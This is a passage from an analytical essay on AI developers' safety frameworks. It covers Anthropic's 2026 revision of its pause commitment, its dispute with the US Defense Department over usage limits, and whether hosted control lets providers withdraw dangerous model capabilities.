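These conditions leave a lot of discretion to the company that would lose by halting. OpenAI's internal safety group can recommend more safeguards, but the chief executive makes the final decision. xAI's numerical limit leaves less room for argument, though a precise limit can still be lenient. xAI's conditions for deployment also include a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies.

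Most of the promises concern models that the company has not yet released. Holding back such a model means losing future sales, but it does not break any customer's product. Anthropic's policy at the time was unusually explicit about models already in use. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it could first try faster measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with one below the danger threshold. No company appears to have withdrawn a public model under such a clause.

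Governments have begun to give the frameworks some legal force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that broke its promise to halt could therefore be breaking the law, but it writes the promise itself and can revise it. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to release a model, or keep it on the market, only if its systemic risks are acceptable.

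### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing unilaterally. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

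The old promise was always conditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace its escape clause through successive versions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required much less, letting the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. By then the promise depended heavily on how competitors behaved, although many readers still thought it was binding.

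Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) also said that the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation and that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high.

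Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 as a precaution. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to face this uncertainty for a long time, and a company that paused alone might appear to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks that rigid promises can do harm if they prove mistaken, because staff work to satisfy the wording instead of reducing the danger. Protecting a model against theft by a hostile state, for example, might require pausing for several years, and he does not think Anthropic should do that while others continue.

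Critics saw the revision as a broken promise. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments could be trusted, and many expected Anthropic to make only efforts that did not interfere much with its business. Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep. But they also pointed out that the revision gave up a way for the company to show that it believed its own warnings. Stopping sales of its best product would have been strong evidence of this, and publishing a report of high risk will not have the same effect.

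They also describe a problem with the old policy that applies to any promise to withdraw. A model that passed a threshold triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had passed. A stricter promise can therefore make testing less candid unless someone outside the company judges the results. The new policy requires regular public risk reports, but it requires outside review only in limited circumstances.

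The collective-action argument is strongest for long pauses in development. A company that stops training for two years may never catch up, while one that takes a model offline for two weeks to repair a safeguard loses two weeks of that model's sales and some customers. Competitors' behaviour is therefore a weaker reason to refuse a short withdrawal, unless their models already offer attackers the same help.

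Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay for as long as the lead lasts. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. The company has therefore retained its promise for the cases in which delay would be most useful or require the least sacrifice, since a withdrawal by a clear leader prevents more harm when there is no close substitute, and a delay sacrifices less when competitors are equally careful.

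In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, according to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Developers cannot plan around this statement because it does not specify what would trigger a pause, and outsiders could not show that Anthropic had failed to consider one.

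### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, it was also under pressure to drop existing restrictions. The US Defense Department, which had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5:01 pm on 27 February to agree.

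The department threatened to cancel the contract and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that would restrict military contractors' use of its products. It also said it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to obtain Claude without the limits. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger and using the Act implied that it was essential. He wrote that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the demand.

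About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department up to six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the designation after the deadline passed. Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Defence officials argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. An army that depends on a hosted model has to worry that the provider will refuse a request during a mission, especially if the provider is known for enforcing its limits. Anthropic's defenders could reply that the company had stated its limits in advance and that the department was free to buy from someone else. The supply-chain label went further than ending a purchase, because it also put Anthropic's sales to other companies at risk.

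A provider that counted only costs would probably have given in. The government was unlikely to make Anthropic pay for harm from surveillance that the government had ordered, so b was small. Refusing, however, put a large contract and many other customers at risk. The refusal also prevented little harm directly, because OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department the same night. Altman said the agreement contained similar principles on surveillance and the use of force, though critics questioned how firmly its wording enforced them.

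Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company may keep a restriction at a considerable loss. Conscience is one explanation. Staff and reputation may also have contributed, since hundreds of employees at competing companies publicly supported Anthropic's position and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Three days before the refusal, Anthropic had given up its pause commitment. The two decisions are compatible because Anthropic could keep its two limits without slowing its development of new models, whereas a long pause would have threatened its position in the industry.

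The government can also force a withdrawal, as it did in June when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, quotes the commerce secretary's account of what Anthropic agreed to before the controls ended, including work with the government on standards for future releases. Within four months, the government had punished Anthropic for restricting Claude and ordered it to withdraw Claude models. A provider that depends on the government's goodwill may therefore find it hard to keep a promise to restrict its models or to leave them available.

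### Can hosted control work as a safeguard?

One argument for relying on hosted control is that a provider can use it quickly and undo it. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours and later restored it with a new classifier, and Google paused one feature of Gemini while the rest kept running. Because a mistaken shutdown does limited damage, a provider can act on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent decision. It can also make a small correction, which is less disruptive than removing the whole model. A company that has released a model's weights can do none of this, however responsible it is.

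Supporters can also argue that others can change a provider's willingness to act. Courts can increase liability, and regulators can order a withdrawal the company would not choose, though such an order only works if someone still controls the model. Even a promise with an escape clause can lead a company to prepare. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on dangerous subjects without the old policy, because the work required many teams with other priorities to cooperate. The classifiers that resist these jailbreaks let the company block a subject and keep selling the model.

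The case against expecting providers to withdraw capabilities is that doing so becomes more expensive as their products succeed. A capability that thousands of firms have built on is the most likely to cause widespread harm and the most expensive to remove. Competition makes the problem worse because customers can switch to another provider, which increases the original provider's loss, and attackers can switch too, which reduces the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If an open-weight model can do the same thing, s may be close to zero, and even a conscientious company could reasonably decide that withdrawal would achieve nothing.

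On this view, the record so far is misleadingly good. Google paused a feature that was three weeks old, Microsoft gave up police sales when it had no US police departments as customers, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o for good only after most users had left. OpenAI had reversed an earlier removal within a day in August 2025, when users objected strongly. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive explained the company's change of policy by saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone. Every competitor can reason the same way, so all of them may keep selling a capability that each would rather see withdrawn.

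The objection is persuasive about long, costly withdrawals that a provider would have to make alone. It is weaker for short or partial withdrawals, and for dangers that no other model yet poses. Anthropic's refusal in February also shows that providers do not always decide by cost. But a developer or a regulator cannot rely in advance on a company's executives to act on conscience, and the executives who refused in February may not be in charge when a similar decision arises.

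Much therefore depends on preparing while a withdrawal would still cause little disruption. A provider that requires customers in critical fields to keep a backup, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend, could test compliance by switching off a model for an hour on an announced date every few months. A hospital whose software failed during the test would find out at a quiet time with staff standing by, and the provider could estimate how much disruption a real withdrawal would cause. Customers would dislike the interruptions, and some might move to a competitor without them. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same test of every large provider.
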